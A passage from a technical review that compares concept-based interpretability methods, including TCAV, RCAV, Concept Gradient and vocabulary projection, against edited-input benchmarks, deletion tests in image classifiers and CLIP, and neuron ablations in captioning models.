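- The matching baseline finds another review with the aspect labels that the edited review would have, and compares the classifier's outputs on the two.
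- S-Learner predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels by regression.
- INLP repeatedly removes directions from the activation that predict the aspect.
- CausaLM trains a version of the language model that no longer represents the aspect.
- ConceptSHAP divides the output among the concept directions according to what each adds to different combinations of the others.
- The observed difference is the formula without the do.

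The table gives average errors for BERT. Direction error is one minus the cosine between the estimated and true effects, size error is the difference between their lengths, and total error is the distance between them.

| Method | Direction error | Size error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
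| Observed difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Directional derivative | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The derivative was no better than a random guess on direction and had the largest size error. It tied for fourth of the seven methods on total error, but that isn't evidence of skill. A method that always predicted no effect would have a size error and a total error both equal to the length of the true effect. The derivative's size error (0.78) and total error (0.82) were almost equal, which suggests that its estimates were about a twentieth as long as the true effects.

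This would also account for a result that Abraham and colleagues do not explain. On a simpler task with only positive and negative reviews, the derivative's size error was 0.30, well below the 0.52 of a random guess. Its total error was 0.31, so it was again predicting almost no change, which is fairly accurate when most edits barely change the output.

The direction error probably comes more from how the concept vector was fitted than from the use of gradients. The vector came from a linear classifier trained to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't, so a direction for "mentions the food" doesn't distinguish good food from bad. Edits to a favourable review usually lower the rating and edits to an unfavourable one usually raise it, but there is no reason to expect the derivative along this direction to change sign between the two.

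INLP, a form of ablation, also receives no information about the intended edit, but removing what an activation contains about the food should lower the prediction for a favourable review and raise it for an unfavourable one. INLP's direction error was 0.59 for BERT and 0.58 for RoBERTa, compared with 1.00 and 1.01 for the derivative. For GPT-2, both methods scored 1.00, so INLP's advantage depended on the model. A fairer test of gradients would fit one direction from bad food to good food and multiply the derivative by the distance a typical edit moves the activation.

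### When the reference effect changes

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that human rewrites only approximate the true counterfactual, and that CEBaB's short reviews with four concepts are too simple. Their benchmark, also for text-only models, starts from a causal graph of at least eight concepts. GPT-4o writes each text from a set of concept values, an invented author and a template. To produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same author and template.

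In the benchmark's dataset of job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing the applicant's gender can change those too. The measured effect includes the consequences of these changes, whereas CEBaB's editors tried to keep the other aspects fixed. A gradient along a direction for gender alone could be right about the effect of gender with education and experience held fixed, but wrong about the effect when they change too.

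Toker and colleagues also test whether a method correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes, which doesn't require its scores to be on the same scale as the effects. Across five models, the best method was right 74% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Like CEBaB's matching baseline, it looks up a similar text with the desired concept value, but it measures similarity with a model trained on the task. LEACE, which erases linear information about a concept from the activations, was right 46% of the time on the one dataset where they tried it, so INLP's good result on BERT doesn't extend to linear erasure in general.

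They tested ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors as a way to rank concepts for a whole dataset, but they didn't test the raw derivative. In the two examples they list, ConceptSHAP's top three concepts included only one of the true top three.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) also uses *CEBaB*'s definition of an effect, but to test a language model's own explanations. It measures how changing a concept in a question affects the model's answers, then checks whether the explanations mention the concepts with large effects.

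### A finite step instead of a derivative

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, kept concept directions but replaced the derivative. Their method, RCAV, moves the activation a fixed distance α along the concept direction and measures the change in the class probability p:

s = p(a + αv) − p(a)

This is steering applied to an image classifier, with α = 10 in the main experiments. Unlike the derivative, it includes any curvature in the later layers, but it still relies on a single direction for the concept.

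They built two benchmarks with known effects for Inception-v3, an image classifier. For the first, they filled pictures of clothing with textures, giving T-shirts spirals and other shirts zigzags during training. They then blended a little of another texture into test images and measured the change in the prediction. For the second, they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in lymph node images, so that contrast became a shortcut to the diagnosis. The true effect was the change in prediction when they altered an image's contrast by 3%.

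| Benchmark and measure | RCAV | TCAV sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, rank correlation with true effects | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Lymph nodes, image pairs in the right order | 92% | 45% |
| Clothing, AUROC | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Clothing, image pairs in the right order | 64% | 53% |

The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RCAV's τ for clothing is only about 0.28. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, here measures how well a score picks out the quarter of images with the largest true effects.

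The lymph node comparison comes from an early layer, where TCAV performed worst. At the three later layers that Pfau and colleagues tested, TCAV ordered 68–70% of pairs correctly (a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.40), while RCAV ordered 83–91% correctly.

They attribute TCAV's failure to its linear approximation, but their own test of step sizes casts doubt on this. A step of 0.1, a hundredth of the usual size, still ordered 81% of pairs correctly and gave an AUROC of 0.93. The average score grew in proportion to the step between 0.1 and 10, as it would if the output were linear over that range. Increasing the step from 0.1 to 10 raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 94%, so curvature may explain some of the gap to TCAV's 45%, but it can't explain most of it.

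A more likely reason is that the two scores measure different outputs. With two classes, a small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so the same logit change has about 25 times the effect at 50%. The true effects are changes in probability, so they include this factor, as does RCAV. TCAV's usual logit gradient doesn't, and neither does the cosine similarity that Pfau and colleagues describe as their TCAV score, because a cosine discards the gradient's length. A derivative of the probability might have done nearly as well as RCAV, but they didn't report one.

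On clothing, RCAV worked at only two layers. To find out why, Pfau and colleagues measured how well a single direction could describe the way the edit moved every image's activation. This accuracy was 24–44% for textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for contrast. If a texture moves different images' activations in different directions, no single vector can represent it, and taking a longer step along one won't help. Low accuracy didn't always mean poor rankings, though. At the layer where accuracy for contrast was 37%, RCAV still ordered 89% of pairs correctly.

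### Shuffled labels as a control

Pfau and colleagues also checked how often each method finds an effect where there should be none. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, they tested the importance of colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, two unlikely combinations. TCAV with its usual t-test gave significant results in 100% of tests, compared with 0% for RCAV after correction for multiple tests.

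RCAV uses a permutation test. It shuffles the labels of the concept images, so that a striped image may count as dotted, then fits a new direction and computes its score. The p-value is the share of 500 such shuffles whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real one. To separate the contribution of the test from that of the finite step, Pfau and colleagues combined each score with three tests. These are the false positive rates for sharks before correction:

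| Test | Finite step | TCAV sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The choice of test accounted for most of the difference. Scores from shuffled labels don't follow a normal distribution, and the t-test underestimates how much they vary. The finite step also helped, but not enough to make the t-test reliable. The rates depend on the assumption that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which nobody confirmed by editing the images.

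These results give reason for caution about the significance test in Visual Concept Ranking, which compares the mean of bootstrap scores with zero. Schrouff and colleagues note that the TCAV software compares a concept's scores with those of random vectors, although the original paper describes a comparison with 0.5. The t-test flagged every control even with random vectors for comparison, a safeguard that the test in Visual Concept Ranking lacks.

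The p-values of the bootstrap test also shrink with more resampling runs. With 100 runs, a word easily passes the correction for 10,000 words if its average score is 0.8 times its standard deviation over the runs. Yet if scores from shuffled labels have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, about 42% of shuffles would give a score at least as large as the word's average in absolute value.

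Testing each word separately, with a correction for a vocabulary of 10,000, would take at least 200,000 shuffles, because the smallest nonzero p-value is one divided by the number of shuffles. Another method needs fewer shuffles. Each time, it shuffles the probe images' labels in the same way for all words, refits the directions, and records the largest absolute score in the vocabulary. After 1,000 repetitions, a word would pass the test if its real absolute score exceeded 95% of those maxima. This requires no further runs of the model, because the activations and gradients stay the same.

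Shuffling the labels protects against noise but not against correlated concepts. In the 90/10 bars dataset, shuffling the colour labels would also break their link with orientation. Directions learned from the shuffled labels would mostly have little to do with orientation, so the real colour direction could look highly significant even though the classifier ignored colour.

### Integrating the gradient along a path

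Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe whole classes, but CEBaB and the rank correlations of Pfau and colleagues test single examples. TCAV can be defended against these results because errors on single images can cancel in an average, and Abraham and colleagues didn't test average effects. The defence doesn't apply to the bars and the shark controls, which test class-level scores.

Another reply concerns saturation. Schrouff and colleagues combined TCAV with integrated gradients. Their score for an activation a, relative to a baseline activation a′, is

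((a − a′)·v) × average of ∇p·v on the straight line from a′ to a

The first factor is how much the image and the baseline differ in the concept, and the second is the average sensitivity along the path between them. The average therefore includes a steep rise early in the path even if the gradient is flat at the end.

If the baseline is the same activation with λ units of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv, the first factor is λ. Multiplying λ by the average slope along the line gives the total rise, so the score reduces to

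p(a) − p(a − λv)

This is a finite step like RCAV's, but it removes the concept instead of adding it. It requires running the later layers twice and uses no gradients.

Other baselines can make the sign harder to interpret. At the last layer of a two-class model with weights w, if the baseline is the point where the model is undecided, the formula becomes

(v·w / ‖w‖)² × (p − 0.5)

Squaring gives v and −v the same score. The score measures how much of the prediction's evidence lies along the concept's axis, but not whether more of the concept would raise or lower the probability.

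With a black image as the baseline, the scores on the bars were near zero for colour and around plus or minus 50% for orientation, as they should be. Irrelevant concepts also scored close to zero on photographs of objects pasted onto scenes. These tests used image classifiers trained to ignore a concept and did not compare scores with measured effects of different sizes. They therefore show that the score can be used to identify an irrelevant concept, but not that it estimates effects accurately. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a reliable direction and has the same problems with confounding as TCAV.

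### Concepts that curve

A straight vector may be a poor description of a concept even when the examples are good. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace it with a function g, usually a neural network, that predicts the concept from the activation. For one concept and an output f, their score is

(∇g·∇f) / ‖∇g‖²

The shortest small step that raises the predicted concept value g by one unit is ∇g/‖∇g‖², and the score is the rate at which the output changes along this step. Because ∇g can differ from image to image, the step's direction can follow a curve. If g is linear, the score has the same sign as ordinary concept sensitivity but measures change per unit of the concept instead of per unit of activation.

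Bai and colleagues first estimated concept effects in a toy problem where the concepts were sine functions of the inputs. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and 0.035 to 0.066 for linear vectors. They then ranked 112 attributes, such as beak shape, for photographs in a bird-classification dataset. On three image classifiers, Concept Gradient's top 30 contained about 98% of the attributes that people had assigned to the bird's species, while TCAV's top 30 contained 61–73%.

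The bird result doesn't measure causal effects, because a method could score 100% by detecting the attributes and ignoring the classifier. Even if the classifier recognised a species by its wings alone, ranking the beak highly would still raise a method's score.

Bai and colleagues can compute the gradient for each concept separately or for all concepts jointly. The separate version also did better on the same benchmark, where the joint version found only 31% of the attributes. But only the joint version holds other concepts fixed, so the two measure different things. For example, if the output is x₀ + x₁ and the two concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁, the separate scores are 1 and about 1.09. The output equals 10c₁ − 9c₀, so raising c₀ by 1 with c₁ fixed lowers it by 9. The joint version gives c₀ a score of −9, which is the effect that do-notation describes if c₀ and c₁ are the only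 concepts.

Concept Gradient can also be wrong when the shortest step that changes a concept differs from how real images change. Bai and colleagues prove that many steps produce the same change in a concept, and they choose the shortest as the natural one. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, the shortest step that adds a stripe is (0.5, −0.5), which leaves the score unchanged, although real stripes raise it. Edited images are the only way to find out which step the concept actually causes.

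*A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) lists Adversarial TCAV as another way to handle concepts that a straight boundary can't separate. The method fits several linear models to different comparison sets and takes their central direction.

### Edited images for vision-language models

Recent benchmarks test vision-language models on edited images, but mostly to evaluate explanations other than concept gradients. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) starts with a model's written explanation of its answer. A language model extracts the visual concepts cited in the explanation, an image editor changes them, and a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B had an overall consistency score of 0.435 out of 1. Scores changed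 little with a different image editor, but more with a different language model for extraction and judging. A later version, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), applies several edits in sequence and judges their cumulative effect.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing concept gradients against edited images. It uses 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs, while the question stays the same. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it kept its original answer after the edit. The study also fits a probe at each layer and compares how far the edit shifts the probe toward the new count with how far it shifts the model's output.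 Computing the gradient along the probe's direction on the original images would make this a test of concept sensitivity.

*V-SEAM* (2025) is another possible source of image pairs. Its edits change one object, attribute or relation at a time, and people filter the accompanying questions to remove implausible changes. *CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) and *CCRV-Bench* (2026) instead test whether vision-language models can reason about causes and effects in a scene. A model could do well on such questions and still rely on ink when answering questions about skin lesions.

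## Ranking concepts by gradient and then deleting them in image classifiers and CLIP

Pairs of images that differ in a single concept are hard to produce, so researchers often test a ranking of concepts inside the network instead. They remove the top-ranked concept's direction from the activation, then the next, and measure how fast the output falls. They can use this deletion test to compare gradients with other ways of scoring the same directions, but it doesn't show whether a direction represents the concept it is named after.

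### From pixels to concepts

According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Samek and colleagues introduced the deletion test in 2015 to compare heat maps of pixel importance. They masked the most important pixels first and recorded the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting confidence curve, and a smaller area means a better ranking. In a variant that masks the least important pixels first, a larger area is better.

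Insertion instead starts from an empty image and adds the most important parts first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. It can disagree with deletion. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which ranks patches of an image, dividing the image into smaller patches improved the deletion score and worsened the insertion score. The paper recommends deletion because the choice of empty image probably affects insertion scores.

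Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, adapted both tests to concepts in image classifiers. They collect a layer's activations on many images of one class and factor them, usually with non-negative matrix factorisation, so that each activation becomes a sum of a few shared directions:

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

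Each v is a concept direction, and each u is that concept's nonnegative strength in the image. The rest of the network runs on the rebuilt activation, and deleting concept i means setting uᵢ to zero.

Treating the strengths as inputs lets Fel and colleagues score concepts with any method designed for pixels. With S as the class logit, four of these scores are:

| Score | Value for concept i |
|---|---|
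| Plain gradient | ∂S/∂uᵢ |
| Gradient times activation | uᵢ · ∂S/∂uᵢ |
| Occlusion | S minus the value of S when uᵢ = 0 |
| Sobol index | E[Var(S given all masks except mᵢ)] / Var(S) |

For the Sobol index, each concept's strength is multiplied by its own random mask between 0 and 1, and the later layers run many times with different masks. The index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every mask except the concept's own stays fixed, so it includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) developed the method for image regions, and *CRAFT* (2022) applied it to concepts.

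### When only a linear layer remains

At a classifier's penultimate layer, the class logit is a weighted sum of the concept strengths:

S = b + u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + …

Here cᵢ is the dot product of concept i's direction with the class weights. The logit's gradient with respect to uᵢ is cᵢ, and deleting the concept lowers the logit by exactly uᵢcᵢ. Gradient times activation therefore equals this drop, regardless of which other concepts have already been deleted.

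Deleting n concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so deleting the n largest contributors lowers it the most. Ordering concepts by uᵢcᵢ therefore gives the lowest possible deletion curve and, by the same reasoning, the highest insertion curve. Fel and colleagues prove this, and their theorem also covers occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the concept, because all of these methods produce the same order at this layer.

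The plain gradient and the Sobol index are not on the list. An example with four concepts and b = 0 shows why:

| Concept | Strength | Gradient | Contribution | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| C | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The logit starts at 2.5. Deleting concepts by contribution takes it to −1.5, −3, −3 and 0, so the five values, including the starting value, average −1. Deleting by plain gradient removes D first, although D is absent from the image, and the average is 0.6. In a linear model the Sobol index is proportional to the square of the contribution, so it ranks strong evidence against the class as highly as strong evidence for it. Deleting by Sobol index therefore removes C second, which raises the logit, and the average is 0.5.

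*CRAFT* tested a ResNet-50 on 100,000 ImageNet photographs for each of five random seeds and found that Sobol indices beat TCAV scores on both deletion and insertion. This is weak evidence against gradients in general, because *CRAFT* normally extracts concepts after the network's last pooling step, where a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. All concepts with a positive weight therefore tie for first place, however much they contribute.

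The theorem applies to the logit of one class. A log-probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so a concept such as fur may add a lot to the "husky" logit but hardly affect the probability of "husky", because it adds equally to the "wolf" logit. The theorem also describes the network running on reconstructed activations. At the last layer of ResNet-50, the factorisation that Fel and colleagues prefer had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, so much of the original activation was missing before any concept was deleted.

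Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) relied on this theorem in *ConSim* when they chose gradient times activation to explain text-only classifiers. They list as a limitation their assumption that text models behave like image models at this layer. The equality holds for any type of input, provided that only a linear layer follows the split. In language models such as Llama-3-8B, a normalisation step sits between the last block and the logits, so the equality holds for activations taken after that step but not before it.

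### Earlier layers

In layers further from the output, the effect of deleting one concept depends on which others remain. Suppose three concepts have strengths u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.9 and u₃ = 1, and the logit is 3 × max(u₁, u₂) + u₃, so either of the first two concepts can supply the first term.

| Score | Order of deletion | Logit before and after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1, 3, 2 | 4, 3.7, 2.7, 0 | 2.6 |
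| Occlusion | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 2.7, 0 | 2.4 |
| Sobol index | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3.7, 1, 0 | 2.2 |

The gradient for concept 2 is zero because concept 1 is slightly stronger. Occlusion underestimates both concepts because deleting either one alone changes little. The random masks often weaken one concept while leaving the other strong, so the Sobol index reflects the importance of both. The Sobol index gives the best ranking here but failed in the linear example, so none of the three scores is best at every layer.

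Fel and colleagues tested eight importance scores at four depths of ResNet-50 and found that the scores were generally more faithful at layers closer to the output. They measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests, and also by deleting random sets of concepts and correlating each drop in the output with the set's total importance. However, each depth had its own concepts, so the trend may partly reflect better concepts at later layers.

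*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by changing the classifier. It uses B-cos layers, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on those inputs. The contributions of concepts at any layer then add up exactly to the logit. Deleting concepts in order of these contributions worked better than ordering them by plain gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers.

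Even there, an input's contribution isn't the same as the effect of deleting it. A simple B-cos unit multiplies the dot product of its input and a unit weight vector by the absolute value of the cosine between them. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4), the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Deleting the second input lowers the output by 3.92, to 1.08, because the cosine also falls, from 1 to 0.6.

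### CLIP's dot product

CLIP scales its image vector v and text vector t to length one and takes their dot product as the match score. If perpendicular unit directions e₁, e₂, … span the space, the score splits into one term per direction:

v·t = (v·e₁)(t·e₁) + (v·e₂)(t·e₂) + …

Each term is gradient times activation, because the gradient of the score v·t along e is t·e. Removing e from the image vector v without changing anything else lowers the score by exactly that term. The gradient alone depends only on the text, so for "a photo of a zebra", ranking concepts by it gives the same order for every image.

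The equality breaks if the edited vector goes back to length one, as CLIP's usual procedure requires. The new score is

(v·t − (v·e)(t·e)) / √(1 − (v·e)²)

Suppose the original score is 0.3 and the image has v·e = 0.6. The effect of removal then depends on how strongly the text vector points along e:

| t·e | Contribution | Change without rescaling | Change with rescaling | Gradient estimate with rescaling |
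|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.072 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.075 | +0.108 |

Removing an irrelevant concept raises the score because the remaining concepts then make up a larger share of the vector. Removing a concept with a small positive contribution can leave the score unchanged. The last column shows the change predicted by differentiating through the rescaling, which for the middle concept is a rise, although the true change is zero.

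When CLIP chooses between labels for one image, rescaling the image vector multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring label stays the same. But rescaling changes the probabilities computed from those scores. It can also change which image best matches a given text, because the factor differs from image to image.

### Removing concepts from two CLIP-based classifiers

Named concepts are rarely perpendicular, so a method must first define what each one contributes. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, train a matrix that maps CLIP's image and text vectors to strengths for 4,751 concepts. The new logit is the sum of the products of image and text strengths, without rescaling. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its predictions agree with CLIP's for 93% of images. Removing the concepts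 with the largest products gave these results:

| Concepts removed | Mean drop in logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | near zero | 1.4% |

Ozdemir and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the concepts cause CLIP's decisions. But they define removal as subtracting the products from the logit, so the drop must equal the sum of those products, even if every concept has the wrong name.

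The changed predictions are more informative, although the random control is weak. An average image has about 490 concepts with a product above 0.01, so ten randomly chosen concepts include only about one of them. Drawing the random concepts from those 490 would test whether the ranking among active concepts matters.

The printed formula also selects the top concepts separately for each class, whereas removing a concept from the image would take it out of every class's score. For example, "a swan" is a leading concept for both black swans and flamingos, so removing it would lower both scores and might not change the prediction.

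These removals don't change CLIP's image vector. The learned concept directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.75, so projecting one out of the image vector would change the strengths of nearly all the others. The experiment shows how the new logit depends on its terms, but removing a direction from CLIP itself could have a quite different effect.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their classifier keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and trains two layers that turn image and text vectors into concept strengths, with negative values set to zero. To score a class, it multiplies the image and text strengths for each concept, adds the five largest products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two strength vectors. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 76.5% before any concepts were removed.

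| Number of concepts | Top removed | Random removed | Only top kept | Only random kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 58.8% | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 41.2% | 62.3% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 27.2% | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

On ImageNet, removing the top three lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 12.9%, compared with 47.8% for three random concepts.

Here the random concepts came only from those that contributed positively to the prediction, typically about ten. Three random picks from ten include at least one of the top three 71% of the time. This overlap explains why random removal did so much damage, and makes the remaining gap better evidence for the ranking.

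Keeping only the top five concepts preserved accuracy exactly, but the design guarantees this. The predicted class's score uses only those five, and since no product is negative, removing other concepts can't raise another class's score relative to it. Removing the top concepts has no such guarantee, because the sixth-largest product moves into the top five when a larger one is removed. The score therefore drops by less than the removed contributions, even before accounting for the change in vector length.

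To test whether the concept names were right, Shi and colleagues increased the strengths of concepts that an automatic labeller had marked as present in each image. Accuracy on birds rose to 83.2%, whereas shuffling the labels across concepts lowered it to 53.5%. This test links the names to the strengths, which deletion can't do. However, the labeller for the training images searched only for concepts associated with the image's true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, they would have leaked information about the correct answer.

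### Scores built from deletion

Occlusion removes one concept and measures the drop, which is also the first step of a deletion curve. This gives occlusion an advantage on deletion curves over methods that estimate something else, such as the effect of adding a little more of a concept. Gradient times activation has the same advantage at the penultimate layer, where it equals the effect of deletion. The theorem justifies replacing many deletions with one backward pass, but it doesn't show that deletion is the right definition of importance.

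Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, built a pixel score called SHAPE to exploit this advantage. A pixel's score is the average change in a class's probability over random masks that hide that pixel. On ResNet-101, SHAPE beat Grad-CAM on both deletion area (0.088 against 0.174, lower is better) and insertion area (0.844 against 0.687, higher is better). Yet most of its heat maps made no sense to a person, and many highlighted regions outside the object.

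Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the tests can be fooled. Their result doesn't quite prove this, because a classifier may depend on regions that look irrelevant to people. It may also react to the masks themselves, since partly hidden images differ from its training data. A score computed from masked images includes those reactions, and a test on masked images counts them as evidence that the score is accurate.

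Deleting concepts has a similar problem, because zero is an arbitrary baseline. An experiment could rank concepts by zero ablation, then test the ranking with mean ablation or edited images. This would show how much of a method's success depends on using the same baseline for the ranking and the test.

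## Neurons for visual concepts in captioning models

To rank concepts and delete them, researchers first have to fit or extract a direction for each one. A network's neurons already have directions, because each neuron has a fixed output vector w. In each layer of a language model, the feed-forward block computes thousands of activations, one per neuron, and a neuron with activation o adds o times w to the running vector at that token position. If a neuron is active on pictures of horses and its output makes the word "horse" more likely, its w is a natural candidate for the horse direction, and researchers can use it without collecting example images to fit one.

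### A gradient score for every neuron and image patch

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons for visual concepts in a captioning model whose language model, GPT-J, was trained only on text and whose image encoder, BEIT, was trained only on images. A single trained matrix connected the two. GPT-J received one vector for each of 196 image patches, followed by the words "A picture of". The tokens nearest to these vectors matched the image no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors, so the translation from image to words had to happen inside GPT-J.

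To find the neurons responsible, they gave each neuron a score at each patch:

g = z · ∂y/∂z

Here y is the logit of the first noun in the caption, and z is the neuron's value just before its activation function. Because that function maps zero to zero, g is the usual gradient-times-activation estimate of how much y would drop if the neuron were switched off at that patch. GPT-J has about 459,000 of these neurons, which gives 90 million neuron-patch pairs per image, and one backward pass computes g for all of them.

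To see what a high-scoring neuron does, Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied its output vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activation into logits, and listed the ten tokens with the highest values. For one neuron in layer 14, these included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". For about half of the top neurons, the tokens were mostly real English words. The words from these neurons had a CLIP score of 23.4 when compared with the images, close to the 23.6 for the model's captions. The score was 21.7 when the researchers paired images and neurons at random.

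### Switching the neurons off

They then switched off the highest-scoring neurons in order. Switching off the top 6,400, or 1.4% of all neurons, reduced the noun's probability by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

The random control rules out the number of neurons and their layers as explanations. But many random neurons may be nearly inactive on a given image, as most of the random concepts were in the CLIP removal test. Neurons that are as active as the top ones but have gradients near zero would be a stricter control.

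Removing fewer neurons often had little effect. One caption, "a cake with a message written on it", stayed the same after 400 neurons were removed, became "a cake" after 800 and became "the day" after 6,400. The effects weren't always specific to the chosen noun. For "the facade of the cathedral", the researchers removed neurons selected for "facade", but the caption lost "cathedral" first, becoming "the facade" after 200 removals.

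As with concept directions, removing a few neurons may have little effect because the remaining neurons carry the same information. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a sum, and a later neuron's response rises with that sum but levels off at 4. Switching off any six of the ten has no effect, but switching off a seventh lowers the response. With all ten active, each has a gradient and an ablation effect of zero, so neither measure would find them one at a time, although the later neuron depends entirely on the group. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) also reported weak effects when manipulating neurons specialised for a domain, such as medical images, with accuracy changing by at most 10%.

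### Scoring neurons by the words they favour

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, score neurons without gradients. If u is the row of the unembedding matrix for the noun, a neuron's score is

s = o · (w·u)

where o is its activation at the last token, just before the model writes the noun. This is a vocabulary projection, because it converts the neuron's output straight into a logit. Apart from the final normalisation, a word's logit is the sum of these scores over all neurons, plus the contributions of the attention layers and the input embedding.

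They compared the two scores on LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, using 1,000 captioned photographs. To get one gradient score per neuron, they took its maximum over the image patches. They then measured how similar each noun was to the tokens that its top ten neurons favoured, using three standard measures of text similarity:

| Model | Score | BERTScore | MoverScore | BLEURT |
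|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Activation times gradient | 0.652 | 0.678 | 0.100 |
| LLaVA | Vocabulary projection | 0.794 | 0.730 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP | Activation times gradient | 0.339 | 0.663 | 0.089 |
| InstructBLIP | Vocabulary projection | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.160 |

For a photograph of a church, the LLaVA neuron ranked highest by vocabulary projection promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", while the one ranked highest by gradient promoted word fragments such as "dex" and "igung".

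This test favours vocabulary projection by design. The score contains w·u, so it selects neurons whose output points towards "church", which is the same property the test measures. A second comparison has a milder form of this problem. Pan and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons for the same noun across five images. The overlap with vocabulary projection was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP, while the overlap with the gradient score was mainly under 10% and under 30%, respectively. Some of vocabulary projection's overlap is automatic, because w·u is identical for every image with that noun.

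### Direct and total effects

Vocabulary projection measures only a neuron's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit if no later layer responds to that output. The gradient score estimates the total effect, which also includes the output's influence through later layers.

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1.5, and its output vector is perpendicular to the unembedding vector for "horse". A later neuron B doubles A's signal and adds the result to the "horse" logit.

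| Neuron | Vocabulary projection | Activation times gradient | Drop in logit when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Vocabulary projection misses neuron A, although the model can't produce the signal without it. The gradient finds both neurons, but their scores add up to 6, while switching off both lowers the logit by only 3. Gradient scores from different layers can count the same path more than once, so their sum doesn't measure how much a group of neurons contributes.

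The two papers also score neurons at different token positions. Schwettmann and colleagues score them at the image patches, where the model doesn't predict caption words. A neuron's output there reaches the caption only if a later attention layer carries it to a text position, so its direct effect on caption words is always zero. Pan and colleagues score neurons at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The gradient score therefore tends to find neurons that process the image, while vocabulary projection tends to find neurons that help produce the word, so the two lists can have little in common even if both are correct.

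### Adding noise and rewriting outputs

Pan and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had identified affect captions by adding random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for a noun. LLaVA had described one photograph as "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" produced a fluent caption that didn't mention the sky, while adding it to the neurons for "tree" produced repeated nonsense about "a Hamon's Garden". The caption did not change when they added the same noise to five random neurons.

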